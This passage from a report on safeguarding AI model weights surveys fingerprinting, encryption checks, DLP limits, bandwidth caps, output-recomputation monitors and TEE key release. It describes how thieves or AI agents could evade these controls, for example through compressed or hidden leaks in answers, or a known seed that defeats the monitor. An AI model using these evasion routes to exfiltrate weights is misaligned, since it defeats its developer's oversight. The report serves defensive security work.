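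| Bin Adil and Aamir | 13 related pairs and 107 unrelated ones | Found all 13 parents, with no false matches | No |
| Chen and colleagues | More than 110 pairs | Separated independent models, models from one series and models with a shared base | No |

These are very good results on ordinary changes. The test in the first study still recognised a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of its original training budget. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports a precision of 98.1 per cent and a recall of 94.6 per cent for Cisco's kit, which implies three missed relatives and one false match. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers.

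The samples are small, however. Finding no false matches in 107 independent trials is compatible with a false-match rate of almost 3 per cent, which would be a nuisance for a company that moves thousands of model files.

A company may also struggle to tell its own models apart. Chen and colleagues compared several openly published models with versions that the same developers had trained further. Their layer curves and three earlier methods all gave similarities of at least 0.997. Such high scores are ideal for recognising a modified copy, but a company that publishes one version of a model and keeps another private needs to distinguish between them. Another of their measures, which compares the directions in which the matrices act, scored the same pairs from 0.18 to 0.82. A filter using this measure might let the published version through and stop the private one.

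In *Models don't have passports*, Cisco's most recent study, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's ancestry remains visible after another company has retrained and renamed it. They used NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. For 22 of these, they found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. Qwen models made up 20.9 per cent of the neighbours, compared with 12 per cent of the catalogue. Nemotron models built on Meta's Llama had no Qwen neighbours. A separate method from the company VAIL, based on comparing models' responses to fixed inputs, put the groups in the same order.

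So traces of ancestry survive retraining and a change of publisher. But an average over 22 models is much weaker evidence than a correct decision about one file, and the study gives no error rate for decisions about individual files. Chang and colleagues describe a fingerprint as a detection signal that does not prove descent. They worked with public models whose makers had documented the ancestry, and nobody was trying to hide it.

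All these studies also compared whole models at rest. Kimi K3 would pass through a gateway as 96 separate weight files, each of which probably contains only some of the layers. Comparing weights directly could still work on one file, but a method that needs a curve across all the layers could not.

### What it costs to change the contents

A holder can change a label without affecting the model, but changing the weights enough to escape a good fingerprint may damage the model, or require computing power and skill to repair it. In *SELF* (2025), a simulated attacker trained Llama 2 further to push its fingerprint away from the original, but the fingerprint stayed close even after the model's performance had become much worse. An attacker in that position loses some of what made the theft worthwhile, which weakens the third premise, that the changed copy keeps its value.

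Some changes to a model weaken its fingerprint. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that extensive further training and the removal of whole parts of a model can substantially alter the features that weight-based methods rely on. Both changes take work, and although an AI agent could probably do much of the programming, it would still need the computing power.

The strongest evidence against relying on this difficulty comes from *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* by Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025). They observe that most robustness tests cover harmless changes. Their own attacks completely bypassed ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models highly useful. They assume the attacker is hosting the model, so the result applies most directly to recognising stolen models already in use, but a company should hesitate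 to assume that its own scheme would do better.

Zhu and colleagues' test for disguised models is a partial answer. It identified every related pair they tried, including some altered by a fairly strong simulated adversary, and it resists attacks that defeated earlier methods. Bin Adil and Aamir are more cautious about their own tool and exclude from consideration any adversary with the resources to retrain a model. Fingerprints like these therefore make theft harder for many holders, but a company cannot count on them against a skilled one.

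### Why encryption defeats content checks

Encryption changes the whole file without degrading the model, because anyone with the key can recover the original weights exactly. Without the key, well-encrypted data looks random, so a scanner can't tell encrypted weights from an encrypted video of the same size by their content, however good its fingerprint is. Metadata-based controls have the same problem with files whose attributes match.

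About 80 per cent of network traffic was encrypted in 2021, and the share was rising, according to Göbel and colleagues. A company can decrypt connections at the gateway, but if the holder encrypted the file before sending it, the company will see only the encrypted file. Software on the machine the holder uses can read the weights before the holder encrypts them, if it is running and checks the file in time.

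A control may still be able to tell that a file is encrypted. The usual measure is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *fᵢ* log₂ *fᵢ*,

where *fᵢ* is the share of bytes with value *i*, from 0 to 255. It ranges from 0 for a file that repeats one byte to 8 for a file that uses every value equally often. Encrypted data scores close to 8. Unfortunately, so does compressed data, because compression removes the repetition that would lower the score.

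More sensitive tests check for small departures from randomness. The chi-squared test compares the number of times each byte value occurs, *Nᵢ*, with the number expected in random data, *E*, and sums (*Nᵢ* − *E*)²/*E* over all 256 values. NIST publishes a suite of 15 tests that also check for features such as repeated sequences. De Gaspari and colleagues compared these methods with their neural network, which did best overall. Its accuracy rose from about 82 per cent on 512-byte fragments to 92 per cent on 8-kilobyte ones.

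Those averages leave out one compression format that none of the methods could reliably distinguish from encryption in small fragments. On that format, the neural network did no better than chance with fragments of up to 2 kilobytes and reached only about 70 per cent accuracy at 8 kilobytes. A 17-gigabyte file contains about two million 8-kilobyte fragments, so a control could combine many results. But De Gaspari and colleagues suspect there is a limit to what any method can learn from byte frequencies alone. They advise against using any one of these tests on its own to drop or allow traffic.

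### Blocking what the control cannot read

As with Purview's unscannable files, the company must either block an unreadable file or let it out. It faces this choice even with unencrypted weight files, because other DLP products have similar size limits.

Google's *View DLP content and rule size limits* lists a maximum file size of 50 megabytes for Chrome and Drive, and Google analyses only the first 10 megabytes of extracted text. Broadcom's *Maximum Size for File Processing in DLP* gives a default of 30 megabytes. Skyhigh Security's *DLP File Processing* lists a limit of 50 megabytes, or 250 for customers with a more advanced plan. The second Kimi K3 file is 68 times larger than that. Forcepoint's *File Size Limits* lists no size limit for some file types, but when those files exceed 100 megabytes, the software extracts no content and checks only the name, the size and a fingerprint that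 requires an exact match.

These limits are reasonable for documents, and a company could overcome them with a detector made for weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool shows that such a detector can work by sampling a small part of a model. Without one, a setting determines whether files that cannot be scanned are blocked or allowed. Google lets administrators allow or block files that Chrome cannot check, including password-protected ones. Broadcom's *You are not seeing DLP incidents for large files uploaded via ZTNA* describes another of the company's products, which either blocks files over 30 megabytes or leaves them unscanned, depending on the "failure mode". Cisco offers a rule for its Umbrella service that blocks every upload over 50 megabytes because the software cannot scan it.

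A rule like Cisco's would stop the Kimi K3 file whether or not the holder had encrypted it. It would also stop datasets, recordings and openly published models. A company could exempt large files that it can read, but it would still have to decide whether to block encrypted ones, which honest staff have good reasons to send. A lawyer may password-protect a contract, and an administrator should encrypt a backup before sending it off-site. Blocking encrypted files might make the company less secure if staff respond by removing the passwords.

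A statistical test would also block some harmless files. If staff send 1,000 compressed files a day and the test wrongly flags 8 per cent of them as encrypted, the control will block 80 harmless files a day. When the control has the whole file, it can do better by trying to open it. It can then scan the contents of an ordinary archive and block an encrypted one, which won't open. The rule then depends on whether the software can read the file, which is what the company needs to know. If a block was a mistake, the requester can offer a readable version.

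Like default deny in general, the rule is more practical at some boundaries than others. Few people should need to send encrypted files out of a computing cluster that stores weights, and the company can approve regular transfers, such as backups, in advance. A readable file could still carry hidden data, which is a version of Lampson's problem with legitimate channels.

### Recognising a stolen model afterwards

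Researchers developed most weight fingerprints to trace where a published model came from, which is easier than stopping a transfer. An investigator can download the whole model, spend days on the comparison and ask other people to repeat it. A gateway has to allow or block a file while the transfer is on hold, possibly with only one piece of the file to check.

Zhu and colleagues have already used this kind of detection to confirm that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2. In a 2025 dispute, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between layer measurements from Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir write that the group's analysis was taken down and that no neutral party could rerun it, so the reported correlation did little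 to settle the dispute.

Some methods can recognise a model even after someone has merged it with others. Each weight in the merged model is roughly a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the originals, so a fingerprint made of sampled weights averages the original fingerprints in the same proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir used this to estimate the proportions in a merge of three models and came within 0.011 of the published figures. They needed a list of candidate models, which the victim of a theft would have.

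A developer can prepare to recognise a stolen model by adding a watermark, which is ownership information placed in the model's weights or behaviour. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) judges watermarks by whether they work, leave the model's performance intact, survive changes to the model, stay hidden and avoid false claims of ownership. It also covers techniques for removing them. Developers usually add watermarks before release, but a thief may take a version never meant for release, so internal versions would need them too.

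The threshold for a match should be lower when screening transfers than when investigating a theft afterward. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation their tool's worst possible error, and the tool reports a match only at a probability of 0.9 or more. For a transfer control, missing a theft is usually much worse than holding a harmless file for an hour, so a company might hold anything above 0.5 for review. In their test, that would have held all 13 related models and at least one unrelated model, which scored 0.66.

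Investigators also need something to examine before they can recognize a stolen model. If thieves publish the weights, anyone can compare them, but if they only offer the model as a service, investigators have to work from its answers. If thieves run the model privately and publish nothing, investigators may never have anything to examine. Weight fingerprints also cannot detect a new model trained on a stolen model's answers, because the two share no weights.

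## Limits on how much data can leave

A copy of Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, even if it is encrypted or mislabeled. A cap on outbound volume relies on this. Equipment at the edge of a network or computing cluster counts the outgoing bytes and slows or stops the traffic when they exceed the cap.

A byte count is technically metadata too. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes the amount and rate of traffic as metadata about a communication. But the holder can't edit a byte count the way they could edit a label, because the company's own equipment measures it as the data goes past, so they can lower it only by sending less data.

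### The time a theft takes

The time needed to remove the weights is their size divided by the outbound rate that the thief can use:

*T* = *S* / (*R* × *u*),

where *S* is the size of the weights, *R* is the rate at which all data leaves, and *u* is the share of that traffic that can carry stolen weights.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Roy Rinberg and colleagues, gives the example of a 1-terabyte model whose servers send out 1 terabyte a day. A thief who could use all of that traffic would need about a day to steal the model. If only 0.5 per cent were usable, the theft would take 200 days. With the same daily traffic, stealing Kimi K3 would take about a day and a half if all of the traffic were usable, and 312 days if only 0.5 per cent were.

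A company can lower *R* with a cap, or *u* with checks on what the traffic contains. A cap on its own has to be very low. If a thief could use every byte, the company would have to cap outbound traffic at 4.3 gigabytes a day, or about 50 kilobytes a second, to make stealing Kimi K3 take a year.

A slow theft gives the company more chances to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft lasting *T* days goes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 per cent, a one-day theft succeeds 99 per cent of the time and a 200-day theft only 13 per cent. Slowing the thief down therefore helps only if *p* is well above zero. Google had 19 months to notice Ding's uploads and still needed an outside tip.

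Delay also makes the stolen weights less valuable, since a model that takes years to remove may be obsolete by the end. But Rinberg and colleagues describe 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, and a theft like that could finish before anyone reacts. The cap therefore has to apply to the total data leaving all the servers.

### From upload limits to a hardware cap

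Ryan Greenblatt set out an influential version of the idea in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He compared the size of a model's weights with the size of everything the model would ever write for its users. If the weights are larger, a company could cap total uploads below the size of the weights and still serve its customers. With that cap in place, even a thief with full control of the servers could not send the whole model out over the network.

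Greenblatt supposed that GPT-6 would take up 100 terabytes and write a short book for every person on Earth, or about 800 trillion tokens in total. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size.

Getting down to 0.1 bits per token is the hard part. Greenblatt proposed putting a weaker model, which the company could tolerate losing, on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write, so the servers send only corrections. In a small experiment, his colleague Fabien Roger got below one bit per token, but the results suggested that reaching 0.1 would need further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the model itself.

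Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that upload limits could, at low cost, force thieves to get past a data centre's physical security. He gave a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

In later comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt found the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers had moved towards smaller models. Kimi K3, for example, is about 1/64 of the size he imagined for GPT-6, so even 10 terabytes of books would be more than six times as large as its weights. However, much of what a recent model writes is intermediate reasoning, which the company can keep inside the data centre.

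Anthropic adopted a form of this limit in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a tier of protections in its own policy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold weights. The company considered these controls more experimental than most of the other new measures, which followed established practice. It gave no figure for the limit.

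The limits were evidently not yet low enough to stop a theft on their own. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company expected to lower them over time until removing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for someone who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. Until then, unusual bandwidth use could alert security staff, who could block the traffic. To set the limits, the company had already had to work out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation for a possible move to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

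However, Anthropic placed "sophisticated insiders" outside the standard's scope, defining them as people who have access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That covers most people with access to the weights, although the company said it would keep strengthening its defences against such insiders.

A stricter version comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach the highest of RAND's security levels by 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), released in March 2026 as a preliminary draft, version 0.1, puts the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each sit inside a single building. Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave each enclave. The company sets the limit based on the model's size and the attackers it expects, so that removing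 the weights would take unacceptably long. The limit is meant to hold even if every other safeguard fails to detect the theft.

The draft explicitly assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If they are not, the company needs different controls. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the outputs small by putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, removing a model's reasoning from its answers, or sending out summaries of results.

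The assumption is easier to meet for a model that does research inside a company than for one with millions of customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips running a large model produces about 1.4 megabytes of text a second. One such group would send out as many bytes as Kimi K3 contains in under two weeks, and 300 groups would take about an hour. A cap that lets all this text through cannot protect the weights by itself, so the company also has to reduce *u*.

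### Recomputing answers on a trusted machine

A compromised server could hide small pieces of the weights in the wording of otherwise ordinary answers. Inference verification limits how much data can leave this way by having a separate, trusted machine recompute a sample of the answers and compare them with what the server sent.

This check works because a language model's output is almost entirely repeatable. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a seed, a starting value that the company can record. Given the same model, prompt and seed, the trusted machine should nearly always produce the same token. If the server has changed a token to carry hidden data, that token will usually differ from the trusted machine's.

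The server's output and the verifier's recomputation sometimes differ even when nobody is stealing data. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations, which affects the rounding, can depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen. The verifier has to accept some of these differences, and a thief can hide data among them.

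Rinberg and colleagues put an upper limit on the amount of this hidden data without guessing how the thief encodes it. If the verifier would accept *k* different tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero for one acceptable token and one for two. Adding up these limits across positions gives a limit for the whole answer. In their experiments, the verifier would accept more than one token at only about 2 per cent of positions.

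The researchers tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with up to 500 tokens per answer. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier reduced the information a thief could send to less than 0.5 per cent. The 200 days in the earlier example come from this figure. Recomputing an answer also takes less computation than generating it, because the trusted machine already has the full text and can check every position in one pass.

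The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower. The detector classifies one token at a time, so the rate is probably per token. On 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, the higher rate would produce up to 5,000 false alarms and the lower one about 50. Either would be too many to investigate one by one, and Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how to combine the alarms.

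The bound on hidden data depends on several assumptions:

- The verification machine and its code are honest.
- A log that nobody can secretly alter records every prompt, answer and seed.
- Thieves cannot predict or influence which answers the machine will check.
- Every outgoing message corresponds to a recorded prompt.
- No data leaves by another route, such as the timing of messages or a stolen disk.

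Within these limits, the paper assumes a strong attacker, who may control the server, its outgoing messages and the customers' prompts. But its assumptions require much the same protection that a reference monitor needs. The trusted machine also needs its own copy of the model, so the company has one more set of weights to guard.

The scheme has a further gap for AI agents. It detects tampering with a model's output, but Rinberg and colleagues say it does not defend against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. If the unmodified model put secret data in an answer, the trusted machine would compute the same answer and detect no tampering.

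### Combining evidence from many answers

A patient attacker might change so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. Checking more answers helps, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) proposes a monitor that adds up weak evidence while keeping the total risk of a false alarm fixed, however long it runs.

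The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*).

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* controls how much each answer changes the score. If *q* is 5 per cent and *λ* is at its highest permitted value, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 10.5 and a clean one halves it. The monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious".

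The monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 200. If the server is honest, the score should not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 0.5 per cent. Allowing another 0.5 per cent for errors in estimating *q* gives an overall false-alarm risk of at most 1 per cent. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used for calibration, so a company would have to recalibrate after an update or a change in how customers use the model.

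Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. They simulated one thief who did not know the seed and one who did. The second could hide changes much better among the innocent mismatches.

| Model | Thief without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Thief with the seed: share of streams caught at the highest leak rate tested |
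|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 100 per cent |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 1.7 per cent |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 100 per cent |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0 per cent |

The monitor detected every stream from the thief who didn't know the seed and raised no false alarms, so keeping the seed secret is worthwhile. When the thief knew the seed, the monitor's success varied with how noisy the model was. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B produced more innocent mismatches that looked suspicious, which made the thief's streams harder to detect. At the lowest leak rates, the monitor missed nearly all of this thief's streams, even on the less noisy models.

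They also tried the earlier token-by-token detector, set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It falsely flagged at least 98 per cent of honest streams and never caught the thief without the seed. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified that alarm rule. But it confirms that the false-alarm rate in their paper, on either reading, is hard to use without a good way of combining results. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers.

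The fastest missed leak on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried only about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking Kimi K3's weights would take roughly 400 trillion tokens. Greenblatt cited a figure of 100 billion words a day for all of OpenAI's models in 2024. The theft would take more than eight years at that volume, and about ten months for a provider with ten times the traffic.

Those 400 trillion tokens would fill around a trillion answers, so a test of 250 answers is weak evidence of whether a theft of the whole model could stay hidden. A longer test would probably catch some of the missed leaks. It would not catch a thief whose mismatch rate is no higher than the monitor's expected rate for an honest server, because the score would never build up.

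### Smaller files and small secrets

Compression lets a thief send fewer bytes. Brown and colleagues found that it could cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days. A company should therefore set its limit on outgoing data on the assumption that a thief will send a much smaller file than the one on its servers.

A cap protects the weights only because they are large, so small secrets are a more basic problem. A limit of 4.3 gigabytes a day would delay the theft of Kimi K3 for a year, but someone could send out all of Ding's documents, at most about 14 gigabytes, in under four days. Encryption keys and passwords are far smaller. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that the slow leaks their monitor misses could carry small secrets, even if they are too slow for a whole model. RAND points out that research ideas can leak without a network at all.

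A company therefore needs other protection for its documents and keys. This is a good reason not to call a cap on traffic from the weight store a general defence against theft, though it is a weak reason to forgo the cap.

### Clusters that need large flows

Machines that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two connected machines with two AI chips each, and found that training sent between 2 and 3 gigabytes a second from one to the other. Answering questions and generating images or video stayed below 1 megabyte a second, although loading a model briefly exceeded that. They were studying limits inside a cluster as a way to check that nobody is secretly training a model, but their measurements also apply to theft. At 2 gigabytes a second, all of Kimi K3 would cross the link in 13 minutes. Any cap high enough to allow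 training would therefore be too high to protect the weights, so the limit has to apply to data leaving the whole cluster.

Researchers can then work inside the boundary. Greenblatt suggested placing their servers in an adjoining data centre, where they could use the model heavily while a second cap limited how much data left for the outside world. In most cases the raw results would not need to leave. Anyone who wanted to download large server logs to a laptop would have to change how they work.

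Training across several sites is much harder to accommodate under a cap. The machines must regularly share updates that can be about as large as the model, so a link fast enough for the updates is also fast enough to remove the weights. In another of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiments, a method that shares updates less often cut the traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which might make a low cap more workable. Thiergart and colleagues still warn that distributed training may be infeasible under their rule, and list the problem as an open question.

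### Drives, exceptions and control of the cap

Under the draft, any transfer too large for the cap leaves on encrypted storage devices. This keeps the network limit low but creates an approved route around it. Kimi K3 would fit on one ordinary drive, which a person could carry through a door in seconds, so the company has to control who may copy the weights, who carries the device and who has the key. The draft requires at least two people for critical operations on the protected models and sets standards for the building.

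Forcing thieves to attempt physical theft is still an improvement, because a remote intruder or an AI agent would need help from someone on site. Greenblatt considered this "a big win", and his design has a single guarded entrance where staff search everyone who leaves.

The holder must also be unable to change the cap. If the cap is set in ordinary network software, anyone who can edit the configuration file can raise it as easily as a researcher can change a label. That could be an administrator, an AI agent that manages the network, or an intruder using the administrator's account. Requiring a second person to approve changes would help.

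Hardware offers stronger protection. Greenblatt recommended outbound cables that physically cannot carry data quickly, with several independent devices counting the bytes. Some of the discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that such a limit can run on a very simple processor, which makes it easier to show that the limit works. Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be small for the same reason. Counting bytes is much simpler than deciding which files are secret, so an upload limit has a better chance of meeting his requirements than DLP software does.

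Legitimate exceptions could still undermine a bandwidth limit. In 2025, Anthropic was working to reduce exceptions to its security controls and bypasses of them, and a bandwidth limit will attract many requests for exceptions. If a team needs to send a partner a 10-terabyte dataset, an administrator might raise the cap for a day, which would allow enough data out to copy Kimi K3 six times. An administrator can't raise the limit of a physically slow cable, but then somebody has to copy the dataset onto drives and carry it out.

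## Hardware-rooted provenance and encrypted weights

A cap on network traffic can't stop somebody from carrying a file out on a drive, but cryptography can still limit what the recipient can do with it. Encryption makes the file useless without the key. A digital signature takes little compute and lets the recipient check who published the file and whether anyone has changed it since, but it does almost nothing to stop a thief.

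### Signed model files

OpenSSF, an industry foundation for the security of open-source software, runs the Model Signing project, with contributors from Google, Meta and other companies. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in a model, lists the hashes, signs the list with a private key and stores the signature in a small separate file. For Kimi K3, a single signature could cover all 118 files. Anyone who changed a file would have to edit the list to match, and the signature would then fail verification.

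The recipient has to run the check. IBM, which signs some of its Granite models this way, tells users to download the complete files, install the checking software and name the IBM identity they expect. Naming the identity matters because anyone can alter a model and sign it with their own key. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), another industry group, likewise expects recipients to first decide whose identity they trust.

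Signatures also cover only part of a model's history. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif notes that OpenSSF's signatures protect model files at rest but not the record of the training data or the model's answers. Two common formats for recording a model's lineage, CycloneDX and SPDX, offer no cryptographic check.

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, specifies how to sign photographs, video and audio. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file, along with a hash that ties the record to the content. A newspaper can then check whether a photograph came from the camera named in its record.

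### What happens when someone removes the signature

Both standards make a record hard to forge but not to remove. Somebody who stole a signed copy of Kimi K3 could delete the signature, and the weights would run as before. C2PA records often disappear by accident, for instance when a website shrinks a photograph.

A missing signature is useful evidence only if most honest files have one. Suppose a share *s* of honest files carry a valid signature and no altered file does. Finding no signature then multiplies the odds that a file has been altered by

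1 / (1 − *s*).

If 5 per cent of honest files are signed, a missing signature raises the odds that a file is dishonest by a factor of only about 1.05. At 99 per cent, the factor is 100, and a recipient could reasonably refuse unsigned files.

Hardware-rooted provenance helps a bank confirm that it has downloaded the real model, but it doesn't stop a thief, who knows where the weights came from and doesn't need proof.

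A company can have its own gateway check signatures, as a recipient would. If the gateway lets out only files signed by a release team, it blocks any file whose signature has been removed. This is a default-deny control with an approval that the requester cannot forge. It works only at that gateway, so a copy that leaves by another route is still a working model.

### Trusted execution environments

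Encrypted weights stay encrypted when they are copied. But Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that data encrypted in storage and over the network normally loses that protection when a model processes it. Weights have the same weakness because a server has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator of an ordinary server can then read them from its memory.

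A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes it as separating running the chip, securing the chip and controlling the data, three roles that one company might otherwise hold. A cloud provider can own the server without being able to see what a customer computes in the TEE.

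Recent server processors can protect an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a physical one), using TDX on Intel processors and SEV-SNP on AMD processors. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's calculations, have a confidential mode that works alongside both.

When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the machine's software. The chip signs the measurement with a key that the server's software should never be able to read. The signed measurement is called an attestation, and a certificate from the chip maker lets outsiders check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

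### How a key server decides

Attestation is useful for protecting weights because a key server can require it before handing over the decryption key. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The model's owner builds and signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and gives a key server the key and the conditions for releasing it.
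2. The operator of the machine starts that software inside a TEE.
3. A verifier sends a nonce, which is a random number that nobody will use again.
4. The software collects signed evidence about the processor, the GPU and itself, all tied to the nonce.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values.
6. If everything matches, the key server sends the key into the TEE over a secure channel.
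7. The software decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

The nonce stops anyone from reusing valid evidence later. The verifier also rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and a GPU in an unapproved state. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must withhold the key if the evidence doesn't match, and must keep the weights encrypted outside the protected machine. The system's logs should record each key release but not the key itself.

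Let *m* be the measurement in the evidence and *A* the set of measurements the owner has approved. Leaving aside the checks on the hardware, the key server releases the key only if

the signature is valid, the nonce is fresh, and *m* ∈ *A*.

*A* has much the same role as *P*, the set of attributes that a metadata-based control permits. An employee can produce an attribute in *P* by typing "Public" in a label, but they can only get an *m* in *A* by running software that the owner approved, because the chip computes *m* from the software itself.

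### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI software in TEEs, proposed the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which uses key release when a developer sends its model to a customer's own servers (Pogorelec, 2026). In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique on the proposal's purpose: "WCM protects the model from the customer." The customer has the files and controls the machines, so it is in much the same position as an employee or AI agent with access to a weight store.

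The manifest identifies the weights and lists the conditions for using them, including the approved measurements and the hardware evidence required. The model's builder and a custodian, who operates the key server, both sign the manifest.

Suppose Moonshot had kept Kimi K3 private and sent an encrypted copy to a bank. The bank starts the approved program in a TEE and asks for the key, and the key server replies with a single-use challenge. The bank's machine returns an attestation tied to that challenge, the running program and a temporary public key. The key server checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the model's key so that only the matching temporary private key can decrypt it. If the bank copies the exchange, it still can't read the weights, because the model's key is encrypted in the copy.

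If a bank employee changes one line of the program, the hash changes, so the measurement no longer matches any in the manifest and the key server refuses to release the key. The server does not check what the line does, so it would refuse after a spelling correction just as it would after someone added a function that writes the weights to disk.

In Siddique's demonstration in Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a request with the approved measurement received a key. The software refused a second request, which had one different measurement and a fresh challenge, and reported that the measurement was missing from the accepted list.

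The demonstration is good evidence that the decision rule works, but it did not test the hardware. Both requests used made-up attestation, the key was a placeholder, and no model was involved. A test suite of 91 cases also passed, but Pogorelec points out that it uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic checks on GPUs. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on Intel and AMD servers in two companies' clouds. A developer considering WCM should repeat the hardware test on its own machines.

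WCM also makes permission temporary. The program in the TEE must renew its authorisation at set intervals, or else stop serving the model and erase the key. This gives the builder something like a way to recall a copy, provided the program really erases the key. Siddique concedes that a change in the example code's recorded status does not prove that the key has gone from memory.

### Why relabelling gains nothing

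The holder of an encrypted weight file gets no closer to a working model by renaming it, moving it, stripping its label, changing its author or sending it out of the building, because the key server does not check the file's name, label or author.

The manifest is itself metadata, and anyone with a copy can edit it. They could add the measurement of their own program, sign the new version with their own keys, and present it to the key server. In Siddique's example, this fails because the key server has already recorded which manifest it will accept. He says that valid signatures alone cannot establish the authority of a policy supplied by the requester.

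In the five-premise argument, hardware-rooted provenance means the control no longer relies on attributes that the holder can write, and encryption makes any copy the holder takes useless without the key. But the company has to trust other people and components instead.

| Trusted party | What could go wrong | A way to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | A flaw or leaked key lets someone produce false attestation | Check for revoked chips; accept only chips the company installed |
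| Key server | It releases the key without proper checks, or an administrator copies the key | Run it separately, with very few administrators |
| Authors of the policy | They approve unsafe software | Require two people to approve each change |
| Approved software | It sends out decrypted weights | Keep it small and let outsiders inspect it |

Researchers and AI agents who only use the model do not appear in this table, which is the main attraction of the approach. A company with thousands of staff and agents might need to trust only a few dozen people who maintain the key server, the policy and the approved software.

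The key server needs particular care, because a thief who gets the key and an encrypted copy of Kimi K3 has the whole model. A typical key is only 32 bytes, far too small for a limit on outbound data to stop.

### Support and speed

The necessary hardware is already in commercial use. Intel offers TDX Connect, which encrypts the connection between a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the processor and one on a GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is dropping SGX, an older kind of TEE, in favour of TDX. The Canadian developer Cohere has added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer its own copy of the serving system. Lahiri's Microsoft article *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends checking systems and software before releasing models to customer-owned machines.

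Most of these products protect a customer's data from the company running the model. Protecting weights from the developer's own staff uses the same chips and attestation, but the developer has to change how its researchers work, which is probably harder than buying the hardware.

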